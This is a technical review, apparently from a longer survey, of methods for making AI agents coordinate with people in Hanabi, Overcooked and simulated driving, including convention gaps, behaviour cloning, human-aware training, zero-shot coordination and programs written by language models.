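A program calculates the probability that each card play will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The *convention gap* is the average of these probabilities minus the actual failure rate. Suppose five plays have failure probabilities of 40%, 40%, 40%, 20% and 60%, and one of them fails. The average is 40% and the actual rate is 20%, so the gap is 20 percentage points. A positive gap suggests that the players understood more than the hints' literal content. It doesn't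 prove that they used a convention, because a partner who tends to hint at playable cards also produces a gap.

The agents came from five levels of *off-belief learning*, a method in which level-1 agents learn to take hints literally and agents at each later level may read more into them. The gap rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 21.7 at level 5. For people, it was 26.2 across 9,017 plays from 425 games on a public website, and 27.6 in a separate collection of games from the same site. Skill doesn't explain the difference, since level-5 agents averaged 24.16 and the people in the first collection averaged 18.52. The human players belong to a community that writes down and teaches its conventions, so the results may not hold for casual players.

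People and level-5 agents share the most common convention, that a colour hint means "play this card". When they played a card immediately after such a hint, the gap was 40.9 points for people and 40.3 for the agents. They differ most in *indirect reference*, where a hint about one card tells the partner to play another. Players call one form of this a finesse. In the clearest cases, people played a card that no hint had touched, just after a colour hint about a different card. If the hints were taken literally, 69.6% of those plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did. Plays that followed a colour hint about another card made up 2.64% of people's plays and 0.28% of the agents'.

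A translator would have trouble conveying a finesse to a frozen level-5 agent. It could show the agent a false colour hint on the card the person wants played, since the agent understands that signal. But a translator limited to the agent's view couldn't see that card and would have to guess its colour. A hint also implies that the unmarked cards are not that colour, so the agent would form false beliefs about the rest of its hand. In the other direction, the agent almost never intends a finesse, so the translator would rarely have one to convey to the person.

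Fukushima and Puphal also paired agents from different levels, and one partner read a meaning into hints that the other didn't intend. Level 5 treats a colour hint as an invitation to play, while level 1 doesn't use hints that way. Level 5's plays immediately after a colour hint from level 1 failed 13.3% of the time, compared with 0.8% in self-play. The pair averaged 19.33 points, less than the 21.09 that two level-1 agents averaged together.

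Losing a single convention may not lower the score much. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped level-5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint, the average score fell only from 24.10 to 22.07, because the agents often played the card a turn later. They also tested eight narrower types of play. Blocking each one separately lowered the score by amounts that add up to 0.77 points, but blocking all eight at once lowered it by 1.84. A translator that misses one convention might therefore do little harm as long as the partners share others that serve the same purpose. This method can't measure the effect of losing indirect reference, because the agents use it too rarely.

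### Depth of reasoning and cloned players

The evidence doesn't support the idea that people simply reason more steps ahead than the agents, even though indirect reference seems to require reasoning about what the partner expects one to infer. In the situations where people and agents use similar conventions, people are about as close to level 2 as to level 5. Fukushima and Puphal tried to reproduce the human results as a mixture of the five levels, with one number for the typical depth of reasoning. The best-fitting number was at the edge of the allowed range, so they couldn't estimate a depth. Adding a constant 14.3 points in the situations where people exceeded every level gave a much better fit.

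They suggest that the agents may be unable to learn indirect reference, however many levels their training has. At each level, an agent interprets past hints as if a fixed earlier policy had given them, so a hint about one card can carry only the meaning that policy gave it. People can learn a finesse, which relies on indirect reference, from a written guide without working it out during play.

Agents that lack a convention might be able to copy it from recordings. Fukushima and Puphal trained one behaviour clone to imitate people from 1,700 games and another on the same number of level-5 games. The table shows convention gaps in percentage points.

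| Card played | People | Level 5 | Clone of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newest card, just after a colour hint about it | 51 to 52 | 56.8 | 59.9 |
| Any card, just after a colour hint about another | 61.3 | 13.7 | −5.7 |
| Any card, just after a rank hint about another | 41.1 | 10.3 | −8.1 |
| Newest card, never hinted | 48.8 | 23.5 | −32.0 |

The clone reproduced the common convention but not the rare ones. When it played its newest card and no hint had touched that card, the play failed 95.5% of the time. It had learned that people sometimes make such plays, but apparently not when to make them. The clone of level 5 kept most of level 5's pattern, so 1,700 games were enough to copy frequent behavior.

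The clone's partner makes this result harder to interpret. The clone of people scored zero in every game with itself, so Fukushima and Puphal measured it in games with a level-5 agent. That agent rarely uses hints to signal a finesse, so a real person who expected one would also have failed. The test therefore can't fully separate a convention that the clone never learned from one that its partner didn't share. Comparison with the level-5 clone doesn't separate them either, because that clone played with an agent whose conventions it had copied.

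More data might also help. Clones of level 5 came closer to their source as the number of games rose from 1,858 to 20,000. Researchers have built human proxies for Hanabi from more than 147,000 games, but this study didn't test them. A translator trained on recordings has the same shortage of data, since plays of a newest card that no hint had touched made up about 1% of the total in the games used for cloning.

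### Changing only the pace

An agent's pace is easy to change without retraining. Roessling, McDonald and Gonzalez tested this at Carnegie Mellon University in 2026 with a self-play agent for Overcooked (*Temporal Alignment Impacts Human–AI Collaboration in a Cooperative Task*). In one study, 91 people played with the agent at its native speed of one action per frame. In another, 85 people played with the same policy, but the program spaced out its actions using intervals recorded from human teams. For comparison, 62 pairs of people played together. Everyone played 20 rounds.

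This tests an intermediary that converts only timing. Mixed teams delivered fewer soups than human pairs at both speeds, although the difference was only just significant at human pace. Roessling and colleagues also divided the mixed teams' deliveries by those of the better uniform team, either two people or two agents. This ratio was 0.13 at native speed and 0.75 at human pace. A ratio above 1 would mean that the mixed team did best.

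Much of that rise may come from a lower standard of comparison. At native speed, two agents deliver far more soup than two people, so the mixed team has a much higher standard to meet. Slowing the agents removed that advantage. Roessling and colleagues write that matching the pace didn't improve overall team performance.

Running the agent at human pace did change how the teams divided the work. At native speed, people did more of every kind of task than the agent did. At human pace, the agent concentrated on putting onions in the pot, while people did more of the plating and delivery. A measure of how evenly the partners shared the work rose from 1.27 to 1.39.

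Once the pacing layer had brought the agents to human pace, two agents did as well as two people, but a person and an agent together delivered about a quarter less. Both kinds of player were fast and skilled enough for the task, so the remaining shortfall looks like a mismatch of habits.

The comparison with human pairs is weaker than it looks from the sample sizes. The researchers excluded people with missing data and those who never did certain parts of the task. This removed 45% of the people recruited for human pairs, compared with 10% of those who played with the fast agent and 22% of those who played with the slow one. The remaining human pairs may have been unusually good.

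Practice may not close the gap either. McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) ran a smaller study on the same software, reported in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*. The 18 human pairs improved steadily over 20 rounds, while the 23 people playing with a self-play agent showed no significant change in team score. These people gradually took over more of the deliveries, but their teams didn't deliver more overall. McDonald and Gonzalez think the agent could do most of the task alone, which would have hidden any improvement by the person.

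Some researchers remove the difference in speed from the game. *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems* (2024) describes a version of Overcooked in which both players move simultaneously, so that the agent's speed can't dominate the team's score. Results from such a version can't show whether a partnership would still work in real time. Roessling and colleagues instead propose training agents at many different speeds, because their agent had only played with partners that acted as often as it did. A similar approach worked for Khoshnazar and colleagues' handover robot, but it required retraining the agent.

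## How does training with human data compare?

Unlike slowing an agent down, human-aware training changes the agent's plan, because the agent practises with a model of human play or is penalised for departing from recorded human behaviour. For example, an agent whose partner never brings a plate can learn to fetch one itself.

### A cloned partner in the kitchen

Carroll and colleagues tested this in five small Overcooked kitchens. Two cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup, put it on a plate and deliver it for 20 points.

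The researchers recorded pairs of people playing, about 16 games per kitchen, and divided the recordings into two halves. They used behaviour cloning on one half to make a model of human play to train with, and on the other to make a human proxy for testing. The clones were crude and sometimes walked into the other player repeatedly, so the researchers made any clone that got stuck move at random.

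In training, the clone plays one cook and never changes. If $\mu$ is the clone's policy, the agent looks for

$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\pi, \mu).$$

The agent learns from reward rather than by copying the clone, so it can become a better cook than the people in the recordings. Carroll and colleagues mostly began with self-play and gradually switched to the clone. Agents that trained with a competent clone from the start tended to let it do all the cooking.

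They compared this agent with agents trained without human data, using either self-play or *population-based training*. In population-based training, three agents practise with one another, and the program regularly replaces the worst with a copy of the best, slightly changing the copy's training settings.

Both kinds scored very well with their own training partners, but their scores fell sharply with the human proxy, where they struggled to match even a plain clone. The agent trained with a clone did much better with the proxy. It came closer to the score of an agent that had trained with the proxy itself, which is about the most one could hope for. (The paper shows these scores only as bar charts.)

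Sixty people then played all five kitchens, each person with one kind of agent. The agent trained with a clone scored highest in three kitchens and about level with the best alternative in the other two. Its overall lead over both alternatives was statistically significant. But the researchers had discarded 41 games that were broken or in which people seemed to be testing the agent instead of cooking. When the games with seemingly uncooperative players were included, the lead over self-play narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06).

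### Why the advantage was smaller with people

Carroll and colleagues suggest that people adapted to the agents. In the most cramped kitchen, the self-play agent always carried soup along the same route, even when somebody was in the way. People learned to move aside, but the proxy couldn't learn. This adaptation helps rigid agents most, so it narrows their disadvantage.

The clones were also poor models of people in two of the kitchens, where they scored well below the average person. An agent trained with such a clone learns to play with an unrealistic partner. The researchers improved their training settings after the user study but reran only the simulations. People therefore played with slightly different agents from those in the simulated results, which may explain some of the difference between the two sets of results.

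The agents still behaved differently in ways that mattered to people. In a kitchen with two pots, the self-play agent used only the top one, and waited there while its human partner filled the bottom one. The agent trained with a clone used both. In a ring-shaped kitchen, self-play agents kept to one direction and, when they met a person coming the other way, kept colliding until the person gave way. The clone-trained agent kept to the short route when fetching soup, but tended to follow the person's choice of route when carrying onions.

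The clone may have helped only because its erratic play prepared the agent for more situations, as any erratic partner's would. Carroll and colleagues thought this unlikely, partly because population-based training had not solved the problem. But three agents with the same network design aren't a very varied population, so that test doesn't settle the question.

### Planning for the wrong partner

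Carroll and colleagues also tried planners, which search for good moves instead of learning them. One planner assumed that its partner would follow the best joint plan, and replanned after every move. It did very well with a copy of itself but badly with the proxy, largely because its plans relied on a partner that moved much faster than people do.

A planner that knew the proxy's exact policy did far better. But when the planner used the training clone as its model and played with the proxy, it often repeated the same few moves until the game ended. The clone and the proxy came from two halves of the same set of recordings, so even a modest error in the human model could ruin the plan.

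The setup exaggerates this danger because the researchers removed all randomness from the clones to keep the search manageable, which makes endless loops more likely. They also tested only two kitchens. The agent that learned by practising with the training clone faced the same mismatch and coped with it. It therefore seems safer for an agent to practise with an imperfect human model than to plan around that model's predictions.

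### Many partners instead of one

A single clone blends everybody in the recordings into one style of play. GAMMA, the method that Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, introduced, learns to generate many different partners. It uses the same kind of autoencoder as the joystick decoders for robot arms. An encoder $q$ summarises a recorded game $\tau$ as 16 numbers, $z$, which represent a player's style. A decoder $p$ predicts the player's next action from $z$ and the game so far. Training maximises

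$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim q(z \mid \tau)}\Big[\sum_t \log p(a_t \mid z, \tau_{<t})\Big] - \beta\, D_{KL}\big(q(z \mid \tau) \,\|\, \mathcal{N}(0, I)\big).$$

The sum rewards accurate predictions. The KL term works as it did for the joystick commands, and here it lets the program draw new styles from a standard bell curve. For each practice game, the program draws a new $z$, and the decoder plays the partner in that style. The agent learns to score well on average over these partners.

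The generator can learn from human games or from games between simulated agents. Human games were scarce. There were 15 for one kitchen and 38 shorter ones for another, while Liang and colleagues could produce 100,000 simulated games. Their best version is trained first on simulated games, and its decoder is then adjusted using the human ones. It also draws styles from around the average style in the human games, so the agent spends less time practising with partners that don't play like people.

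Eighty people recruited online played one-minute games in two kitchens. In Counter Circuit, players can carry onions around a central counter or pass them across it. Multi-strategy Counter adds tomatoes, and a wrong ingredient can ruin the soup.

| How the agent trained | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| With one clone of people (Carroll and colleagues' method) | 53.5 | 85.3 |
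| With partners generated from human games | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| With a varied population of simulated agents | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| With partners generated from that population | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| With partners generated from that population and human games | 91.1 | 93.1 |

The agent that used both kinds of data had the highest score in each kitchen, but its lead over the single-clone method in the second kitchen could easily be chance (p = 0.43). The paper's text reports leads of 60% and 43% over the strongest rivals, but the scores in its table give a lead over the best earlier method of 20% in the first kitchen and 9% in the second.

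Generating partners from human games alone raised the score in one kitchen and lowered it in the other, so a few dozen games may not be enough to learn a useful range of styles. The generator also can't produce strategies that are missing from its training data. One simulated population never learned to use tomatoes, and an agent trained with partners generated from it scored only 34.7 in the tomato kitchen.

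The study also shows that testing with a human proxy can be misleading. When Liang and colleagues tested with a proxy, the single-clone method ended up doing about as well as GAMMA, because it had trained for that kind of partner. With real people in Counter Circuit, it scored 53.5 and GAMMA scored 91.1. The same bias may have inflated the advantage that Carroll and colleagues found in simulation.

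### Keeping self-play close to human driving

In most driving research that uses human data, the agent trains with copies of itself and is penalized for driving unlike people. Cicero's planner learned Diplomacy with a similar penalty for playing unlike people.

Cornelisse and Vinitsky (2024), in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning*, first trained a clone $\tau$ on 30 minutes of driving. This came from 200 nine-second scenes in a public dataset from Waymo, the self-driving car company. They then trained a new policy $\pi$ in self-play to minimise

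$$\mathcal{L} = (1 - \lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} + \lambda\, D_{KL}(\tau \,\|\, \pi).$$

The first part is the loss from PPO, an ordinary reinforcement learning method, which here rewards the agent only for reaching its destination. The second part measures how far the agent's choices are from the clone's in the situations the agent meets. Suppose the clone brakes 90% of the time in some situation and accelerates otherwise. The divergence is 0.37 for an agent that brakes half of the time and 1.76 for one that brakes 10% of the time. Cornelisse and Vinitsky used a weight $\lambda$ of 0.06, so the agent can still depart from human habits when that earns enough reward.

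They tested the agents on 10,000 new scenes. When the same policy drove every car, 6.4% of cars collided with the penalty and 8.9% without it. When the policy drove one car and the program replayed the recorded movements of the others, the rates were 14.7% and 27.3%. The penalty therefore helped much more in unfamiliar traffic. The clone collided about as often as the penalised agent in replayed traffic, at 14.4%, but reached its destination only 44% of the time, compared with 76%. (The collision rate of 3% in the paper's abstract comes from the training scenes, with the same policy in every car.)

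Chang, Rangesh and colleagues (2025), in *SPACeR*, replaced the small clone with a much larger model of human traffic, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which sees the whole scene while the agent sees only its surroundings. Their method gives the agent an extra reward for each action that the model considers likely, and also applies a KL penalty:

$$r_t = r_t^{\text{task}} + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t \mid s_t), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{PPO}} - \beta\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

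Here training maximises $\mathcal{L}$, so the penalty has a minus sign. The two policies also appear in the opposite order from 2024. This order severely penalises the agent for doing something people almost never do, while the 2024 order severely penalises it for almost never doing something people often do. The project page for *SPACeR* prints the 2024 order, so it is unclear which version produced the results.

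The KL penalty produced most of the gain in realism, which is measured from 0 to 1 by how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic. The method scored 0.74, plain self-play 0.71, and self-play with a small clone's penalty 0.72. Replacing the traffic model with one a tenth of the size lowered the agent's realism only to 0.73.

Driving more like humans didn't make the cars safer with one another. The project page gives collision rates of 2% for the new method, 4.3% with the small clone's penalty and 1% for plain self-play, all in simulated traffic where one policy drives the cars. Chang and colleagues don't report how often these agents collide when driving alongside replayed human drivers, so their results are stronger evidence that the agents drive realistically than that they coordinate well with people.

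### How much driving data is enough?

The large traffic model behind SPACeR was trained on Waymo's full dataset of 500,000 scenes, or about 52 days of driving. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (June 2026), Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues measured how little human data was enough. They returned to small clones and the 2024 order of the penalty, but trained each agent on 20 billion steps of simulated driving, or about 63 years. They also directly penalised collisions and leaving the road.

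The table gives percentages for 10,000 new scenes. A collision counts as the agent's fault if the other car was in front and the agent was moving towards it. A drive succeeds if the car reaches its destination without colliding or leaving the road.

| Human driving used | Collisions, same policy in every car | Collisions in replayed traffic | At-fault collisions in replayed traffic | Off-road in replayed traffic | Success in replayed traffic |
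|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 96.7 |
| 10 minutes | 1.0 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 94.1 |
| 30 minutes | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 96.8 |
| 3 hours | 0.2 | 1.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 97.3 |
| 30 hours | 0.0 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.1 | 97.6 |
| 52 days, imitation without self-play | 6.1 | 4.4 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 65.4 |

Training with thirty minutes of human data cut at-fault collisions by two-thirds. More data made no clear further difference to at-fault collisions, though total collisions kept falling slowly. With only ten minutes of data, total collisions rose and fewer drives succeeded.

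The success rate with 30 minutes of human data was 96.8%, almost the same as with none, because the agent had fewer collisions but left the road more often. That trade may be worthwhile, since a collision at speed is usually worse than clipping the edge of a road.

The 30-minute figure also leaves out some of the human data. Each simulated scene took its road map, starting positions and destinations from a Waymo recording, and the researchers used up to 50,000 scenes. With only 10 scenes and the same 30-minute clone, the at-fault collision rate was 14%. Someone still had to collect the recorded positions, although they are easier to obtain than clean records of what drivers did.

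The penalty increased the average number of steps the agents took to finish a scene from 38 to 64. They also kept longer distances, stopped cutting in and gave way at junctions. The collisions they caused were usually milder, with 2% above the 15 mph threshold for serious injury risk, compared with 23% for plain self-play.

### Replayed drivers do not react

Like the recorded drivers in Andreas and colleagues' test, the replayed cars can't respond to the agent. If the agent arrives at a junction a second earlier than the original driver did, a replayed car may drive into it. In one of SPACeR's demonstrations, a car changes lanes and the replayed car behind hits it because it doesn't slow down. Counting only at-fault collisions removes some of these cases, but an agent that drives at a human pace along a human route still has an advantage, because the other cars' movements fit the original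 driver's timing.

Agents can also learn to exploit the replay. Cornelisse and colleagues trained some agents in replayed traffic. These agents caused collisions there in 0.2% to 0.3% of scenes, but in 0.8% to 1.2% when copies of the same policy drove the other cars.

Another test used simple rule-based cars that stay in their lanes and keep a safe distance from the car in front. On 200 scenes chosen because many paths crossed, 30 minutes of human data lowered at-fault collisions from 4.9% to 2.6% in replayed traffic, but only from 3.8% to 2.8% among the rule-based cars. Among the rule-based cars, the rate was 3.6% with three hours of data, close to the 3.8% with none, and 2.2% with thirty hours.

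Part of the benefit in replayed traffic may therefore come from fitting the recording. Similarly, in Overcooked, the advantage of human data shrank once the partner could adapt. The rule-based cars aren't people either, and none of the three driving studies put a live person in another car.

### Retraining the agent or translating for it

Unlike translation, human-aware training requires a new agent, but this isn't much of a burden with a fast simulator. Cornelisse and colleagues trained each driving agent in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card, and Liang and colleagues needed about a day for each cooking agent. A translator makes more sense when the original training took a lot of time or computing power, when nobody has access to the simulator any more, or when the agent has passed safety tests that a new one would have to repeat.

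Both approaches can work with small amounts of human data, but they need different kinds. The cooking and driving agents learned from what people did, and Waymo's sensors could record driving without anyone speaking. The translators in the driving games with messages needed records of what people said and what the speaker could see at the time. The studies of human-aware training described here involved no messages, so they tested habits of movement and division of labour, while the translation studies tested signals.

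Human-aware training also affects more of the agent's behaviour. The cook learned a new strategy of using both pots, and the car learned to give way. If an agent's plan already suits people and only its labels are unfamiliar, changing the plan is unnecessary and could make the agent perform worse, as the slower driving and extra off-road errors suggest.

Both approaches have trouble with people who differ from those in the recordings. An agent trained with one clone may be poorly suited to other partners, and a translator fitted to one group may mistranslate another group's messages. The translator should be easier to replace, since a new group needs only a new translator, not a new agent. GAMMA instead trains one agent for many styles in advance, which avoids collecting data on each partner but works only if the generator covers the styles that people use.

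No study seems to have compared the two approaches directly. None of the cooking or driving studies in this section included a translator. Cope and McBurney compared their translator with behaviour cloning, but not with an agent that learns by practising with a clone. A fair test would give both methods the same recordings of people who talk while they cook, then have new people play live with each agent. Some groups would differ from the agent only in the words they use, and others would also divide the work differently. Translation should do better with the first kind of group and retraining with the second, but nobody has measured by how much.

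## Can agents coordinate with strangers without a translator?

Translation and human-aware training both rely on information about people. Zero-shot coordination starts with only the rules of the game, so the designer has to find a way of playing that a stranger is likely to match. Researchers still compare new work with three methods from 2020 and 2021: Other-Play, Off-Belief Learning and Fictitious Co-Play.

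### Scrambling the labels

Hu and colleagues introduced Other-Play in 2020, in the same paper as the lever game. It changes self-play in one respect: in every practice game, the program gives each player its own random relabelling of the game. In Hanabi this means the colours. A card that one player sees as red may look blue to the other, and the program converts every hint to match. The agent learns the policy

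$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\, J\big(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\big),$$

where $\Phi$ is the set of the game's symmetries. A private code such as "red means discard your oldest card" now fails in most practice games, because the partner usually sees some other colour. Training therefore favours habits that don't depend on which colour is which.

Hanabi agents from separate training runs averaged 2.52 points together, and 15.32 when they had trained with shuffled colours. An extra training task, in which the agent predicts whether each of its own cards is playable, raised the average to 17.65 by itself, and the two methods combined raised it to 22.07. The benefit of shuffling depends heavily on the rest of the training, since Muglich and colleagues' agents also trained with shuffled colours but averaged only 8.61 together.

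Other-Play requires someone to list the game's symmetries beforehand. It also can't remove a convention that treats all colours alike. One of Hu and colleagues' agents used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

The 20 board game club members averaged 15.75 points with an Other-Play agent, compared with 9.15 with a self-play agent. They ran out of lives in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. They kept their points when this happened, whereas the Hanabi studies from 2025 and 2026 described below count such a game as zero. Hu and colleagues trained the Other-Play agent themselves but downloaded the self-play one, so the relabelling may not explain the whole difference.

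### Taking hints literally

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, tried to control how much an agent reads into its partner's actions. At each step the agent makes two assumptions that don't fit together. It assumes that a fixed policy $\pi_0$ produced everything that has happened so far, and that everyone will follow the policy it is learning, $\pi_1$, from now on. The value of a situation is then

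$$V(\tau) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \tau, \pi_0)\; V^{\pi_1}(h).$$

Here $\tau$ is what the player has seen and done, and $h$ is one possible full history of the game, including the hidden cards. $P(h \mid \tau, \pi_0)$ is the probability of that history given $\tau$ if everyone had followed $\pi_0$, and $V^{\pi_1}(h)$ is the expected score from there on under $\pi_1$.

At level 1, $\pi_0$ acts at random, so the agent can't infer its partner's intentions from a hint. Suppose the game has just begun, no green cards are in view, and a hint marks one card as green. Three of the ten green cards are 1s, so the level-1 agent assigns a probability of 0.3 to the card being playable. Players who use colour hints only for playable cards would be certain that it is playable.

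The assumption about the future gives the agent a reason to hint. If it expected random play from then on, a hint would waste a turn. Because it expects a partner who makes good use of literal facts, it learns to reveal the facts that matter. Without conventions, level-1 agents averaged 20.92 points in Hanabi self-play. Level 2 uses level 1 as its $\pi_0$ and can infer, for example, that a partner who passes up an obviously good move probably knows a reason not to make it.

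Hu and colleagues proved that a given $\pi_0$ leads to exactly one $\pi_1$, once the designer fixes how much randomness the agent uses in choosing actions. Two teams with no contact should therefore arrive at the same agent, and neither needs a list of symmetries. The proof covers turn-based games of limited length. Training takes a lot of computation because it needs a simulator that can play out imagined situations.

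Agreement between two such agents doesn't imply agreement with people, since human Hanabi players use conventions that these agents rarely or never learn.

### Practising with many partners

*Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) varies the agent's training partners without changing the game or the agent's beliefs. Its method, Fictitious Co-Play, first trains 32 agents separately in self-play. It saves a version of each agent before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end of training. A new agent then practises with all 96 frozen versions.

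Partners from separate training runs learn different conventions, such as which way to step when two cooks meet head-on. Early versions of these partners serve as unskilled teammates and require no extra training. In Overcooked, teams with a human proxy delivered 10.6 soups per game when the agent had practised with both early and fully trained partners, but only 4.7 when it had practised with fully trained partners alone.

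In a study with 114 people, agents trained with Fictitious Co-Play scored higher than agents trained by self-play or with a clone of human play, and people preferred them as partners. But the clone was a weak baseline, because Strouse and colleagues had recorded only five human games per kitchen and used half of that data for the proxy.

Training partners that all pursue the highest score can't represent a person who wants something else. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) gives the example of a kitchen where onion soup takes the fewest steps, so every self-play partner makes onion soup. If a person decides to make tomato soup, an agent trained with those partners spoils the soup.

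### Varied partners and varied kitchens

Researchers have since looked for better sources of variety, and two studies from 2026 tested the results with people. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, penalise practice partners for coming close to certain situations, such as standing in a particular spot. Each penalty forces the partners to find another way of doing the task. The program gradually stops penalising situations the task requires, such as picking up a plate.

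In one test by Kang and colleagues, four agents must each go to a different one of four destinations, which they can divide up in 24 ways. Self-play agents earned 990 with their own partners but 77 with separately trained ones. With such unfamiliar partners, Fictitious Co-Play agents earned 236 and agents trained with the new method earned 957. Forty people then played Overcooked with the agents, and the new method had the highest average score in all five kitchens and the fewest collisions per soup. Kang and colleagues tuned their method to each environment but ran the rival methods from published implementations, which may account for some of the lead.

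Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, vary the kitchen as well as the partner. Their partners learn by self-play in thousands of randomly generated kitchens, and the program saves early, middle and late versions. The final agent $\pi_c$ then practises with random partners $\pi_p$ in random kitchens $m$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{m,\,\pi_p}\big[S(\pi_c, \pi_p; m)\big] - \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}},$$

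where $S$ is the team's score. The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}}$ is the agent's error in predicting the next moment of the game. To predict that moment accurately, the agent has to anticipate its partner's move, so the term pushes it to model the partner. Without it, scores with separately trained partners fell.

Seventy-three people each played one short game with each of six agents, in one of two kitchens that the new agent had never encountered. The new agent scored significantly higher than all five others, four of which had trained in those kitchens. People also rated it more adaptable and less frustrating.

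The two studies didn't test each other's methods, so it is unclear which works better. Both used the original Overcooked, where each player sees the whole kitchen and neither has anything to tell the other. Their results are good evidence about how well the agents share space and tasks with people, but not about whether they would understand a person's signals.

### Hanabi with imitations of human players

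Signals matter in Hanabi, but tests with people are slow and hard to repeat. In *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025) built human proxies that any researcher can test an agent against. The team collected 101,096 two-player and 46,525 three-player games from a website whose players follow the H-group conventions, a published guide to hinting.

Dizdarević and colleagues began with behaviour cloning, but the clones were fragile. The three-player clones scored zero in around 70% of games with one another. The researchers then improved the clones through self-play, with a KL penalty for departing from the original clone, much like the penalty Cornelisse and Vinitsky used for driving. The finished two-player proxies average nearly 23 points when playing with themselves. They predict a person's actual move 63% of the time, compared with 66% and 71% for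 the two clones they came from, so they are much more reliable but slightly less human-like.

To stop researchers from tuning agents to the proxies, Dizdarević and colleagues keep the proxies private. An entrant registers in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games over the internet. The team also released only 3,079 human games, 1,858 of them for two players, to encourage methods that need little data. These were the first two-player results:

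| Method | Human games used | Average score with proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | none | 21.04 |
| Practice with a clone | released games | 19.41 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | none | 14.01 |
| Other-Play | none | 13.91 |
| Self-play | none | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given the conventions | none | 9.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | none | 5.43 |
| Clone | released games | 2.12 |

Off-Belief Learning beat every method that used the released games. But an agent that practised with a clone of the full collection scored 22.59, so human data helped when there was enough of it. Part of that score may be due to the clone and the proxies sharing a source. Liang and colleagues' tests in Overcooked also suggested this bias.

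DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, chose each move directly and played only 100 games. It did better with three players, where it scored 14.62, the highest of any entrant, though there was no three-player Off-Belief Learning agent to compare it with.

Dizdarević and colleagues checked the proxies only against recorded games and clones. They leave games between the proxies and live people to future work.

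### Programs written by language models

Newer language models do much better when they write a whole policy in advance. In November 2026, Chirra and colleagues gave each model the rules of a game, a place to write and run code, and two hours to write a program that would work well with partners written independently by others. The model repeatedly tested and revised its drafts, but it could test them only in self-play and had no access to the internet or the simulator's source code. The finished program then played without the model's help. Chirra and colleagues ran this six times per model, with differently worded instructions, and paired the resulting programs.

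The agents played Overcooked V2, where one cook can see which soup to make and the other can't. The table shows scores for three of its six layouts, first in self-play and then with a separately made partner. Each wrong soup subtracts 20 points, so scores can be negative.

| Method | Demonstration | Recipe button | No agreed signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 172 / 36 | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 |
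| Other-Play | 149 / 47 | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 22 / 1 | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 |
| Programs by GPT-6 Astra | 198 / 191 | 138 / 137 | 161 / 155 |
| Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 / 196 | 134 / 134 | 174 / 172 |

In the demonstration layout, the informed cook can put the first ingredient into a pot that both cooks see. Some of the programs do this, and the other cook fetches more of the same ingredient. The cooks don't have to agree on a code because the ingredient shows the recipe. In the second layout, the informed cook can give up 5 points to display the recipe. The third layout has no signal with a fixed meaning, so the partners have to settle on one during the game.

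Programs by different models also worked together, and Astra's and Fable's made the best pairs. Weaker models did worse. Revision also helped. On the demonstration layout, Astra's first drafts averaged 148 together, and its final versions averaged 191. Hayler and colleagues may have seen so many failures because they used older models and a single attempt.

The instructions also mattered. When Chirra and colleagues asked only for the highest self-play score, the stronger models produced a larger gap between self-play and cross-play. Capable models can evidently invent private conventions as readily as neural networks can, but avoid them when asked to work with a stranger.

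### Had the models seen the kitchens before?

The language models' training data may have included descriptions of these benchmarks, an advantage the neural networks didn't have. Chirra and colleagues tested this by asking the models to name the six layouts, draw them and describe what made them hard. GPT-6 Astra couldn't name any of the layouts or explain what made the layouts hard, yet its programs beat every earlier method. Claude Fable 5.1 named all six. None of the models could draw a layout exactly.

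A model can use knowledge that it fails to recall when asked, so the questions don't rule out an influence from training. Two layouts that the researchers designed themselves provide better evidence, because memorised solutions can't explain the results on them. On the first, Astra's programs scored 74 in self-play and 66 with one another, while neural self-play agents scored 90 and 31. On the second, Astra's programs scored 81 and 77, and the neural agents scored 80 and 36.

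Shared background is harder to dismiss, because all these models learned from large amounts of human writing and may have learned similar ideas of what is sensible in a kitchen. Chirra and colleagues accept that this may help, and point out that people also rely on shared ideas when they cooperate with strangers. Shared background could even help with human partners, but every game in the study was between programs.

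### Conventions supplied as text

Common sense isn't enough in Hanabi if the other players have agreed on what their hints mean. Chirra and colleagues therefore gave some of the models the first level of the H-group conventions as text, with worked examples. They tested the programs with the proxies from Dizdarević and colleagues' challenge and with Will-Hanabi, a bot that hobbyists wrote to follow the conventions.

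| Agent | Self-play | Separately made partner | Human proxies | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 24.12 | 23.76 | 19.70 | 5.19 |
| Fable's programs, no conventions supplied | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
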